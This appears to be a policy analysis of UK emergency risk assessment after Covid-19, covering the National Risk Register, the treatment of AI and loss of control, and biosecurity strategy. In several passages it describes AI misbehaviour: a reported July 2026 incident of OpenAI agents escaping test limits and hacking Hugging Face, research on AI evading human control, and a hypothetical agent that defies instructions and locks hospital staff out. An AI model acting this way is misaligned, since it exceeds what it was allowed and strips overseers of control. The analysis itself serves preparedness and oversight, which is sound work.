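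The engineers were only partly responsible for the improvements. The UK Government told a House of Lords committee on extreme risks that it had already identified many of the committee's proposed improvements through its own lessons exercises and other reports. The pandemic had also made the need for change obvious. In January 2025 the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the progress but warned that the government still had to consider how chronic and acute risks affect each other.

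Old and new risk scores are hard to compare because the period over which likelihood is estimated has changed. In 2019 officials used one year. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) used five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts, as does the 2026 edition. The percentages that separate the likelihood bands did not change, and each is five times the one below it. A rare event is about five times as likely over five years as over one, so a natural hazard can move up a band although the danger is the same. For example, the 3% annual chance of an influenza pandemic belonged in the 1–5% band, but its 14% chance over five years belongs in the 5–25% band.

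The longer period is better for planning, but using two periods can mislead people who compare accidents with attacks. Suppose a laboratory accident and a deliberate release of the same virus each have a 0.3% chance of happening in a year. The accident's likelihood is 1.5% over five years and the attack's is 0.6% over two, so the attack falls in a lower band. A minister who glanced at the grid would conclude that the accident was more likely. Anyone who uses the grid to divide money between the two should first convert their likelihoods to the same period.

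### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined why preparations had failed. It held hearings on preparedness in June and July 2023. Its evidence included the *Expert Report on Resilience and Preparedness* (Alexander and Mann, 2023), which it had commissioned on how Britain plans for emergencies. The inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, covers the years from 2009 to early 2020. Starmer (2024), the prime minister, told Parliament the report had concluded that processes, planning and policy in all four nations of the United Kingdom had failed their citizens.

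The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that pandemic planning was built around influenza. The national strategy, written for influenza in 2011, was out of date by 2020. Officials had considered too few scenarios, and the people who might have questioned this did not do so strongly enough. The inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says that "groupthink", the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way, often undermined expert advice.

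These faults reinforced one another. A planner who doubted the influenza scenario could find apparent support for it in the strategy, because both started from the same disease. The influenza scenario was reasonable, but it was a mistake to have no other scenario on that scale.

That mistake looks more obvious in hindsight than it was in 2015, because the Inquiry knew which disease had come, whereas officials then had to choose among many. The Inquiry said only that better planning might have avoided some of the harm to people and the financial cost. It also named causes that no risk assessment could have removed, including poor public services, widespread ill health and inequality.

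### The recommendations and the government's reply

The Inquiry made ten recommendations. Several overlap with the engineers' advice, but others concern who runs the system and who checks it. One calls for "red teams", groups that challenge the assumptions behind a plan. The UK Government (2025) replied in January 2025 that it broadly agreed. The table lists the recommendations most relevant to assessment and review.

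| What the Inquiry wanted | Reply in January 2025 | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A range of scenarios for each risk, including prevention, combined risks and the country's capacity to respond | Agreed, but kept the single worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities | Still reviewing the method; changes due from 2027 |
| One UK-wide strategy for the largest emergencies, reassessed at least every three years | Called a single strategy unwieldy; preferred a plan for each risk | Resilience Action Plan in July 2025 and a pandemic strategy in March 2026 |
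| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Agreed to regular exercises without promising that interval | Exercise Pegasus took place in autumn 2025 |
| Findings published within three months of an exercise, and an action plan within six | Agreed to publish, but said that findings from the largest exercises might take 12 months | Report on Pegasus due in winter 2026 |
| A report to Parliament at least every three years | Kept its annual statement | Government closed the recommendation in 2025 |
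| Red teams from outside government | Agreed that red teams work; promised to strengthen its own | Red team examined the government's response capabilities |
| An independent statutory body | Accepted the need for independent advice; postponed a decision on how to provide it | Refused the body; tested expert panels instead |

The new pandemic strategy came 15 years after the one it replaced. The government has a fair argument against a single document, because risks change at different speeds and devolved governments control much of the response. But it did not commit to the three-year reassessment, the part of the recommendation meant to keep strategies up to date. The detailed plans for each catastrophic risk are also internal, so outsiders cannot check their age or contents.

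The UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) counts open and closed recommendations, but the action taken on a closed recommendation does not always match what the Inquiry asked for. The Inquiry wanted a ministerial committee on resilience chaired by the head or deputy head of the government. The government set up the committee with the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, as chair and closed the recommendation. The Inquiry also wanted the reports to Parliament to compare the costs of accepting and reducing each risk. The UK Government (2025) closed that recommendation with an update that described an annual statement on risks and preparedness but did not mention such a comparison.

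Ministers also kept the lead-department model. A minister defended it as valuable for "lower-scale emergencies", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In the written reply, ministers kept it for catastrophic risks too. The Cabinet Office now co-leads on those risks, but a department still does most of the planning.

The delay over scenarios is harder to defend. In 2021 the engineers warned about relying on one scenario, the Inquiry repeated the warning in 2024, and changes from the latest review of the method will not begin until 2027. The government has made some progress in the meantime. Departments must consider several scenarios when they assess impact, and the NSRA shows different versions of a risk separately if they need very different responses. The health security agency also studies a wider range of health hazards in its own assessment.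 But the government still regards one demanding scenario as the right standard for building capabilities for use in many emergencies. That standard is sensible for deciding how many ambulances to buy but less so for deciding which drugs to develop, because the drugs needed depend on the disease.

The Inquiry wanted people from outside government to challenge the principles and evidence behind the government's plans. In 2026, the government set up a dedicated red team for the first time to challenge its National Capabilities Assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. The exercise covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. But according to the Cabinet Office, the assessment measures preparedness against existing reasonable worst-case scenarios. A red team that accepts those scenarios can find that Britain has too few testing laboratories for the pandemic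 in the plan, but may miss that the government has planned for the wrong kind of pandemic.

### The independent body

Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called the statutory body the most important of her ten recommendations, but the government at first avoided committing to it (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The body would have advised all four governments, assessed the country's preparations and recommended what capabilities it needed. Hallett wanted a temporary version within a year so that work could begin before Parliament passed a law.

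By July 2025 the UK Government had decided that a new statutory body was unnecessary. It pointed out that the National Audit Office, the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee and the NSRA's expert groups already examined its work. But the first two existed long before Covid-19 and did not prevent the failures the Inquiry described.

The government's alternative is a series of expert panels, each examining one large risk and chaired by someone from outside government. Panel members will read documents, interview officials and recommend improvements. The government has promised to publish their conclusions and its response unless secrecy prevents it. This could work well because a panel on a single risk can include people who know that subject thoroughly, whereas a permanent body might have only one or two.

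The panels have less protection than a statutory body would. The Cabinet Office instructs the UK Resilience Academy, a government training centre, to convene them, so ministers could slow or stop the programme without asking Parliament. The first full panels were due to start work in April 2026. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that it had run a pilot in December 2025 and was still using the lessons to prepare for the full programme.

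### What each review would have caught

The engineers and the Inquiry wanted similar changes to the method: more scenarios, more attention to combined risks, a better measure of preparedness and more outside challenge. The engineers reached their conclusions three years earlier and with far less effort, although they were working during the Covid-19 pandemic and so had some hindsight too. The government also found the engineers' advice easier to accept, since it could change a scoring method without moving power between departments.

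The engineers were commissioned to examine the method, and they relied on interviews and workshops to check what officials told them. The Inquiry could check by demanding documents, including the SARS plan, which nobody produced.

If the engineers and the Covid inquiry had examined the invented country with the DNA firms, the engineers would probably have objected to its single scenario, a natural outbreak, and asked for others, including a laboratory accident and an attack. They would also have wanted officials to revisit the risk as biology advanced. Their alternative grid includes a question about what prevention is already in place. The health ministry might have answered by listing its vaccines and hospital exercises. Someone from the science ministry or a DNA firm would have been much more likely to mention that nobody checked DNA orders, so the engineers' advice to involve people from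 across the system might have mattered more than the grid.

A public inquiry would have found the same gap with more certainty, by asking each ministry for its screening rule and learning that none existed. But the inquiry would have come after the outbreak. Hallett's proposals were partly meant to get someone to ask such questions in advance. An outside red team could place a fake order with the DNA firms, and an independent body could ask every year which ministry was responsible for those firms. Britain's new panels could do this too, provided that a panel on pandemics looks at how an outbreak might start as well as how the health service would respond.

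Britain's health department has been preparing response plans for five routes by which a disease can spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by contact, and through carriers such as insects. This corrects the fixation on influenza, and it would help with an engineered virus, which also has to spread somehow. But it may not be enough against a deliberate attack. An attacker can release a virus again in another city after the first outbreak is under control, and the police and DNA sellers would have to help stop that. A country could have a good hospital plan for every route and still let sellers deliver unscreened DNA fragments.

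## How AI entered Britain's National Risk Register

While revising their risk assessment method after Covid-19, British officials also had to decide where AI belonged in it, and they classed it as a chronic risk. In the July 2026 edition of the National Risk Register (NRR), AI appears mainly as something that makes other emergencies more likely, above all cyberattacks. Loss of control over AI apparently has no entry of its own. By October, ministers had begun work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which is the kind of work a register entry is supposed to prompt.

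### From a foreword to four pages

In the foreword to the 2023 register, the UK Government named AI among the technologies "transforming our world" and bringing both opportunities and risks. This showed planners that ministers were thinking about AI, but not what to prepare for. The government had left chronic risks to a separate process, which was still unfinished when the next register appeared in January 2025. That edition covered chronic risks in two pages, and a minister later confirmed that AI was one of these risks.

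The separate process led to the Chronic Risks Analysis, published on 8 July 2025. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Its four pages on AI focus on frontier AI. The UK Government described the danger as AI "outpacing safety measures, misuse, and potential disruptions to society and the economy".

Much of the entry deals with harms that build up gradually. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, automation could put people out of work and shrink the tax base, and unequal access to the technology could widen global inequality. The entry also covers deliberate misuse, including fraud, disinformation and images of child sexual abuse. The longer-term uncertainties it lists are how many jobs AI will destroy or create, and whether countries will start an AI arms race that makes it harder to agree on controlling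 misuse.

A diagram in the entry links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. The other two, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, are acute. The diagram is probably the most useful part of the entry for emergency planners, because it identifies existing plans that advances in AI might upset. It does not show how large any of these effects might be.

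The entry does not mention loss of control; the closest it comes is the phrase about outpacing safety measures. It lists three examples of action already under way, none of which is an emergency plan: the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models; an AI laboratory for the health service; and a research programme on AI and cyber defence.

### What the chronic label changes

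The table compares a typical acute risk with AI as the Chronic Risks Analysis presents it.

| | Acute risk, such as a cyberattack on water supplies | AI as a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A reasonable worst case that all planners share | Short sketches of possible futures |
| Likelihood | A score from 1 to 5 | No score |
| Lead department | One department owns the risk and updates its assessment | None named in the entry |
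| Response plan | The lead department plans from the scenario | Examples of action, which "may not represent current government policy" |
| Exercise | Officials can rehearse the scenario | Advice on running a workshop |

This affects how people can use the document. A water company that reads about a cyberattack on water supplies can work out how long its pumps might be down and how many tankers it would need. From the AI entry, the company can learn that AI may make cyberattacks more likely, which is useful but doesn't identify anything specific to buy or rehearse.

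The chronic method has one strength, its workshop procedure. The UK Government advises organisations to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which they combine. Participants keep the most challenging scenario, trace its consequences up to 20 years ahead, and decide what their organisation should change. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware and firms try to hire more security staff, but there are too few skilled people.

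The paper suggests beginning with a workshop where "nothing is rejected as too improbable". Officials choosing acute risks, by contrast, exclude anything below a minimum likelihood. A workshop participant could therefore raise a loss of control of AI without first estimating its probability, but nobody has to act on the resulting scenarios.

Departments can still write emergency plans for AI when it is labelled a chronic risk, but the register gives them no reason to. AI enters emergency plans mainly through the rule that the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks contribute to it. The rule works for cyberattacks, which already have an entry and an owner, but not for a danger outside every existing entry, because that danger has no owner to apply it.

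### Criticism from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent British think tank that works on extreme risks, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* on 30 September 2025. The paper argued that the government lacked the emergency powers to deal with a disaster involving AI, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Ministers would have to rely on laws written 20 or 50 years ago for other purposes. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull the levers they had and find that "they're not really attached to anything".

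The report made 34 proposals, which the Centre hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill. The proposals would let ministers make AI companies hand over information in an emergency and restrict public access to their models. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. Gevao explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, that the Centre wanted leading AI companies to take part in testing the country's readiness. The Centre considered the existing safeguards "imperfect and fragile" because they relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments.

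The Centre organised its proposals around four objectives taken from Britain's approach to biological security: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. It asked the government to publish an AI Security Strategy on the same model. A national strategy, regular exercises and powers to respond would fill several of the gaps in the right-hand column of the table above.

Shaffer Shane assumed that Britain would not regulate the models themselves, so more dangerous models would be in wider use than he would ideally want, and the country should prepare for the results. This assumption makes the proposals easier to accept for a government that wants AI companies to invest. It also means a great deal depends on what ministers can do in the first hours of a crisis.

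The power to restrict access is the hardest of these to rely on. A company can cut off British users, or everyone, from a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded. The Chronic Risks Analysis warns that open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers. Many leading developers are American, so a British order might need the US government's cooperation to take full effect. A power to demand information would probably work better, because a company with many British customers has good reason to answer.

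The Centre turned to loss of control in February 2026, when it published two reports on the subject, according to the list of its publications preserved on Longterm Wiki's page *AI*. The first, on 2 February, described a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for detecting and analysing worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world. The second, on 3 February, was called *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*. The Centre was treating loss of control as a risk in its own right, seven months after the government had left it out of its published analysis.

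An observatory of this kind would help with the lack of history that makes AI so hard to score. Officials could rely on more than opinion if they knew how often AI systems evaded instructions in minor ways, and whether this was becoming more common. They still could not tell from a count of small incidents how often one would grow into a disaster.

### A question in Parliament

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied five days later but did not say whether it would. In his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the government kept all the risks in the register under review and that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk. He then pointed to a separate AI risk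 register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

This answer weakens the charge that the government had overlooked the danger, since officials had written scenarios for it. But DSIT's register does not seem to be public, whereas the NRR is meant for businesses, charities and local emergency planners as well as officials. A hospital cannot prepare for a scenario it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether DSIT's scenarios have likelihood scores or whether any department has written a response to them.

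Another question to DSIT, filed the same day, was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparations for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the department, answered on 5 March. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. He described AISI's research into whether AI systems could evade human control and tended to misbehave. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals.

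Narayan did not name a committee, a plan or an exercise. The research he described may make a loss of control less likely and is worth funding, but the question was what departments would do if it happened anyway. In a third answer, also in Parallel Parliament, he said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress". That possibility does not fit well with a label meant for challenges that weaken a country over many years.

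Officials had good reason to hesitate because there was still little evidence to support one likelihood band over another. According to the House of Lords Library, AISI reported in December 2025 that some of the capabilities an AI system would need to evade human control were improving. But no one knew how quickly they would advance or whether AI systems would use them, and experts disagreed about when, if ever, such a loss of control would become a significant risk.

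### The seven risks added in July 2026

The 2026 edition of the register had seven new risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). Together with the UK Government guide published alongside the register, that announcement suggests the following list:

- interference in British democracy
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
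- other disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

The Cabinet Office also mentioned a new risk of a cyberattack on police systems. The total is seven only if this is the same entry as the disruption to criminal justice. Officials removed one risk, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because Britain now relies on them less.

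None of the seven is an AI risk as such, but AI appears as a cause of the cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber entries to a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI. According to the UK Government guide, AI can automate the launch of attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and allows less skilled people to carry them out. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

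The register's scoring system can hide AI's contribution. Suppose officials put the chance of a serious cyberattack at 6% over two years, and better AI tools then tripled it to 18%. Both figures fall in the 5 to 25% band, so the entry would stay where it was on the grid. A much smaller rise, from 4% to 6%, would have moved it up a band. Even when an entry moves, a reader cannot tell how much of the change is due to AI and how much to hostile states or neglected software.

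The guide still classes "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk. Loss of control was not among the seven additions, and Jarvis had pointed to DSIT's register when an MP asked about it in February. The 2026 National Risk Register therefore seems to have no separate entry for loss of control, unless officials widened an older one. The classified assessment behind it may contain more.

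Of the new entries, digital resilience failure comes closest to describing an AI system that evades human oversight, since it covers widespread computer breakdowns that no attacker intended. But unlike an ordinary fault, such a system might resist people's attempts to stop it, so a plan based on the 2024 outage would lack some of the necessary steps.

If officials added an entry for loss of control, they would estimate its likelihood over five years, as they do for accidents, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. They use two years for attacks, and that period would make more sense for loss of control too, because AI also changes very fast.

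The Cabinet Office also announced a large national exercise for 2027, called Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, which will probably involve ministers and hundreds of officials. It will test how the government copes with hybrid attacks, in which a hostile state combines methods such as sabotage and hacking. The scenario may well involve AI, but it will remain classified. An exercise about hostile states would only partly prepare the government for an emergency that no hostile state caused.

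### The case for treating AI as a cause of other risks

The UK Government prepares, with good reason, for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. If a hospital's computers fail, doctors need paper records and a way to reach the laboratory, and at first it makes little difference whether a criminal, an AI agent or a bad software update caused the failure. Money spent on backup systems helps in all three cases, while a plan for one imagined AI disaster might not help in any of them.

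Treating AI as a cause also avoids the double counting that was a problem in RAND's assessment in the United States. In Britain, an outbreak caused by an AI-designed virus would go under biological attack, with AI as one reason such an attack had become more likely. The people updating that entry would also be those who know most about outbreaks.

A single AI entry could even do harm by focusing plans on the wrong scenario. British planners spent years preparing for one kind of pandemic and then faced another. If officials had chosen a reasonable worst case for AI in 2023, they might have picked a flood of fake videos before an election, and by 2026 their plans would have barely covered AI agents. The broad description in the Chronic Risks Analysis has probably remained more relevant than a detailed scenario from 2023 would have.

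These arguments are strongest when AI helps people do something already in the register, and much weaker for loss of control. Suppose an AI agent that manages bookings for a group of hospitals stops following instructions and keeps locking staff out. The hospitals can switch to paper, as they would in any computer failure, but someone also has to stop the agent, perhaps by persuading its developer to withdraw the model in the middle of the night. A plan built around common consequences covers the switch to paper but not contacting the developer.

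The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned in October that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to respond to, and that Britain would need new expertise and capabilities. If so, the cause of an emergency matters to the response, and the register's list of consequences that different emergencies share isn't enough.

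A reasonable compromise would be to leave most of the AI material where it is and add one acute scenario for loss of control. The register already treats cyber risks this way, with a general entry for cyberattacks and separate ones for particular targets. The government could revise the scenario as the technology changes and would need to publish only enough detail for hospitals and utilities to plan.

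### The measures of October 2026

In July 2026, the same month as the new register, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The register could hardly have taken account of this. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what it meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether he thought those rules adequate. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had doubted a year earlier.

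By then Narayan had become minister for AI. He attended Cabinet and held posts in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A minister of that rank is better placed to give orders to other departments than a junior minister at DSIT was. It is unclear whether DSIT's AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios, moved with him.

On 12 October the government announced a set of measures, citing the growing power and autonomy of AI systems. The table shows how far each measure had progressed, according to the Cabinet Office announcement.

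| Measure | Stage reached on 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems | Two pilots had helped find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses; the government is extending the programme |
| Decide how to respond to incidents involving AI agents | The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI had started work |
| Identify and report near misses | The government "will look at" how to do this |
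| Strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules against AI risks | The government "will explore" this |
| Test the latest AI models | AISI had started evaluations |
| Support methods for verifying AI developers' claims about safety and testing | Details to follow "in the coming months" |

Only the first has produced results so far, and it uses AI to strengthen ordinary cyber defences. This is worthwhile because it makes attacks less likely to succeed, whether a person or an AI system launches them. The work on AI agents could eventually produce the response plan that was never required when AI was labelled a chronic risk, but the government has not said when that work will finish or whether departments will rehearse the plan.

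The announcement also named loss of control, which ministers will consider as they look for ways to protect essential services through the Bill. In March Narayan had said that the government would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. His tone was firmer, but he did not commit to a particular law.

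The Bill is not law yet either. According to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, it had reached the report stage in the House of Commons by May 2026, and Parliament carried it over into the 2026–27 session. It does not seem to have advanced since. Adding to an existing bill is quicker than starting a new one, which may be why ministers did that instead of introducing the AI bill the Centre had hoped for.

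Compared with the Centre's proposals, the measures go furthest on incident reporting. They do not appear to include an emergency power to restrict access to a model, regular exercises with AI companies, or a published AI Security Strategy. Ministers could still add the emergency power to the Bill, since they say they will work out the details with legislators, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

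Near-miss reporting may be the most valuable of these ideas for the register, because it would give officials a record to base a likelihood score on. Its value will depend largely on who has to report. The government wants the Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. If only their operators had a duty to report, a hospital would have to report an agent that misbehaved on the hospital's network. But the July incident began in a test of OpenAI's agents, so no British hospital would have had anything to report. The government would also need reports from AI developers to learn of a case like that.

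## Britain's Biological Security Strategy and its progress reports

Britain has had a published strategy for biological threats since 2018 but has none for AI emergencies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted ministers to follow the same model for AI. The government replaced the biological strategy in 2023 and has since published two progress reports. In the second, in July 2026, it claimed to be on track to deliver all its medium-term commitments by 2028. This may well be true, but the published list of those commitments does not include synthesis screening, in which sellers check orders for DNA. The checks were still voluntary three years after ministers first suggested them.

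### Why the government replaced the 2018 strategy

The UK Government's *2018 UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018) was the first to bring together all of Britain's official work on biological risks. It identified serious risks including new infectious diseases, deliberate attacks, accidental releases and dual-use research, with few obvious gaps. But less than two years later, Covid-19 showed that officials had not prepared adequately for a new disease, even though the strategy had identified the threat.

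The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) explains why the government replaced its 2018 strategy. The Integrated Review, a wider review of security, defence and foreign policy, had called for a refresh because biological risks were changing so fast. It had also judged that a terrorist group would probably carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. Covid-19, Ebola and mpox had also each caused an international health emergency since 2018.

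Before officials wrote the new version, the Cabinet Office issued an open call for evidence and then held a series of roundtables, according to Rose, Nelson and colleagues, who contributed to both (*Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, 2023). The law firm Freshfields summarises the replies to the call in *UK biological security strategy public consultation response indicates increased*. Respondents worried that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens were multiplying while guidance and oversight fell behind. They also wanted periodic reviews, and public monitoring against clear goals and timelines. The government has since carried out the reviews but done much less of the monitoring.

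### What changed in 2023

The 2023 strategy kept the four pillars of the 2018 version (understand, prevent, detect and respond) but changed who was responsible for what. The UK Government set 15 outcomes under the pillars and named lead departments for them. All 15 serve one goal for 2030, which is that Britain should be able to withstand many kinds of biological threat and should lead other countries in innovating responsibly. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster became the lead minister, with a duty to report to Parliament every year. A senior official would answer to the minister for the whole programme, and a new unit in the Cabinet Office would track it.

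Britain assigns responsibility for synthesis screening more clearly than the United States, where five bodies share the lead. In Britain, screening falls under Outcome 5, and the science department, DSIT, is the only lead, so Parliament knows whom to ask if nothing happens. Mauroni, in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, also prefers the British approach. He thinks American strategies suffer because they rarely match specific risks with distinct responses.

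Outcome 5 is that Britain should be "a world leader in responsible innovation", and the government's indicators of success are mostly commercial or diplomatic. Small biotechnology companies should have room to grow, investors should find Britain attractive, and other countries should see it as an example of good practice. DSIT could meet all these indicators even if British firms kept shipping fragments of dangerous viruses. The department also has a conflict of interest common with dual-use technologies, because it promotes the industry it is supposed to keep in check.

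Rose and colleagues welcomed the strategy but asked for milestones and specific, measurable targets for each outcome by September 2023. They could not tell whether the £1.5 billion a year the government said it was spending on the work was new money. Most of the strategy's outcomes do not contain a number, though some do, such as the aim of having vaccines and treatments ready within 100 days of a new pandemic threat.

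The strategy also made two promises that would help with threats without precedent. Officials would forecast every year how long-term trends might affect biological security and publish a redacted version where possible. They would also set up an external board of scientists, innovators and investors to challenge the minister and the senior official. Neither the forecast nor the board appears by name in either progress report, although other expert groups do.

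### The reports of 2025 and 2026

Pat McFadden, then the lead minister, updated Parliament in October 2024, 16 months after the strategy came out. In a written statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 24th October 2024* (2024), he confirmed that the new Labour government had adopted its predecessor's strategy. The UK Government published the first full account of progress, *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), in July 2025.

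The UK Government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) later summarised that first report as showing that officials had delivered "100% of the short-term commitments". The figure is less impressive than it sounds because several commitments only required officials to plan something: to "scope" an early-warning system and a surveillance network, audit forensic laboratories, and draw up a roadmap towards response plans. The percentage also doesn't show that officials had gone further on some of these. By May 2025 they had a working prototype of the early-warning system, the Biothreats Radar.

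The UK Government's second report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), restates the previous year's commitments and then lists what the government has done. This is good practice because it lets outsiders compare the two reports. The table compares them on some of the main aims.

| Aim for the next 12 months, July 2025 | What the government reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put the Biothreats Radar into full use across the four nations | 14 departments and agencies use it; it helped in a hantavirus outbreak |
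| Hold a national pandemic exercise | Held; findings to follow |
| Publish a new pandemic strategy | Published in March 2026 |
| Complete a UK-wide plan for respiratory pandemics in health and social care | Tested a plan during the exercise |
| Write a standard procedure for detecting and tracing engineered pathogens | Produced draft guidance |
| Take respiratory metagenomics from 10 to "up to 30" NHS trusts | 18 active NHS sites |
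| Implement the screening guidance, with legal force if necessary | Surveyed its uptake; decision on legal force still to come |
| Update the internal measures of progress | Kept up twice-yearly internal reporting; published no results from the measures |

The record is respectable, particularly for a programme spread over so many departments, but the restated promises do not always match the originals. In 2025 the UK Government aimed to put the screening guidance "on a statutory footing if deemed necessary and appropriate". In 2026 it described this only as a commitment to implement the guidance. It had also promised policies on the convergence of engineering biology with emerging technologies, but the restated version mentions only the misuse of biological data. Screening and convergence both return in the list of aims for 2026–27, where they look new to anyone who has not read the earlier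 report.

### From ten trusts to 18 sites

Respiratory metagenomics shows how much an assessment of progress depends on how one counts. An ordinary test for a lung infection looks for particular microbes. A metagenomic test sequences all the genetic material in the sample, so it can detect microbes nobody thought to look for, possibly including engineered ones.

If a "site" is the same as a "trust", a minister could accurately describe the service's growth from 10 to 18 in several ways. The number of sites rose by 80%. The service reached 60% of the maximum of 30, but completed only 40% of the planned expansion, adding 8 sites of a possible 20. Because the aim was "up to 30", any increase would arguably have met it.

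The units may also differ, because one NHS trust can run several hospitals. If the 18 sites belonged to 12 trusts, the expansion would have added two trusts out of a possible 20, or 10%. The original ten trusts might also have had more than ten sites, in which case the number of sites grew less than it appears. The published figures don't show whether either was the case.

A site can also count as "active" before it offers a full service. The UK Government described the 18 active sites as "establishing" services, and it aims to have 30 active sites by 2027, of which no more than 20 would be mature and run all year. To reach 30, the programme would have to add 12 sites in a year, one and a half times as many as it appears to have added in the last one.

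This can still fairly be called progress, since the average time to a diagnosis was seven hours, against two to three days for standard tests. That figure is more useful than the number of sites because it measures what the service does for a patient and how early doctors might notice something unusual. A related national system that collects the data centrally was receiving it from eight large hospital sites. The best measure of the ability to spot an engineered virus in the first few patients is probably the number of hospitals that run the tests all year and send in their results.

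### How the account of AI and engineering biology changed

The UK Government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy already warned that people could use DNA synthesis to build new pathogens, and that more people had the skills to do dangerous research cheaply. It was much more positive about AI, and included an admiring case study of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But it did mention that combining biology with AI and robotics created new opportunities for cyberattacks.

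The first progress report briefly added that AI tools and engineering biology offered better drugs and vaccines but could introduce new risks of misuse. By then the UK government also had a permanent team testing how far advanced AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and was working with AI companies on the results.

The change in July 2026 was much larger. The UK Government gave the subject its own section and admitted that technology was moving faster than policy, "creating gaps in oversight, biological security regulation, and preparedness". It warned that attackers might corrupt the data used to train biological AI or tamper with automated laboratories. It also mentioned mirror biology for the first time in these documents, describing it as a longer-term danger. Mirror biology is the attempt to build organisms from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which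 natural immune systems might fail to recognise.

Most action so far helps officials understand or detect such threats. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 on what frontier models can do, including in biology, and will report again. British and Canadian officials held a first computer-based exercise in spotting signs of genetic engineering. New research has improved the government's ability to tell whether an organism was grown in a laboratory. The government also announced £115 million for defences against AI threats, but this covers autonomous AI agents as well as biology.

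There is less to report on prevention. The government intends to "scope options to legislate" on AI-enabled biological risks, as soon as parliamentary time allows. Scoping comes well before a bill, and many of the short-term commitments of 2023 also involved scoping. On mirror biology, officials plan to follow the science and talk to other countries. That seems enough for a technology they consider medium- to long-term, but doing so little is harder to justify for the gaps in oversight that the government says exist now.

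### Synthesis screening from 2023 to 2026

Each of these documents since 2023 has mentioned screening, and each time a binding rule has remained a possibility. In the strategy, measures against misuse "could include incentivising DNA sequence and customer screening" and requirements for selling or using benchtop machines that print DNA. Rose and colleagues urged the government to commit formally to pursuing regulation of both the sellers and the machines.

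In October 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ran a workshop for DSIT, where researchers, officials and companies discussed the technical and policy obstacles. A year later the UK Government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which is voluntary and applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in Britain. The government said in another policy paper that wider access to these materials might bring "a small increase in biosecurity risk", which may explain why it did not start with a law.

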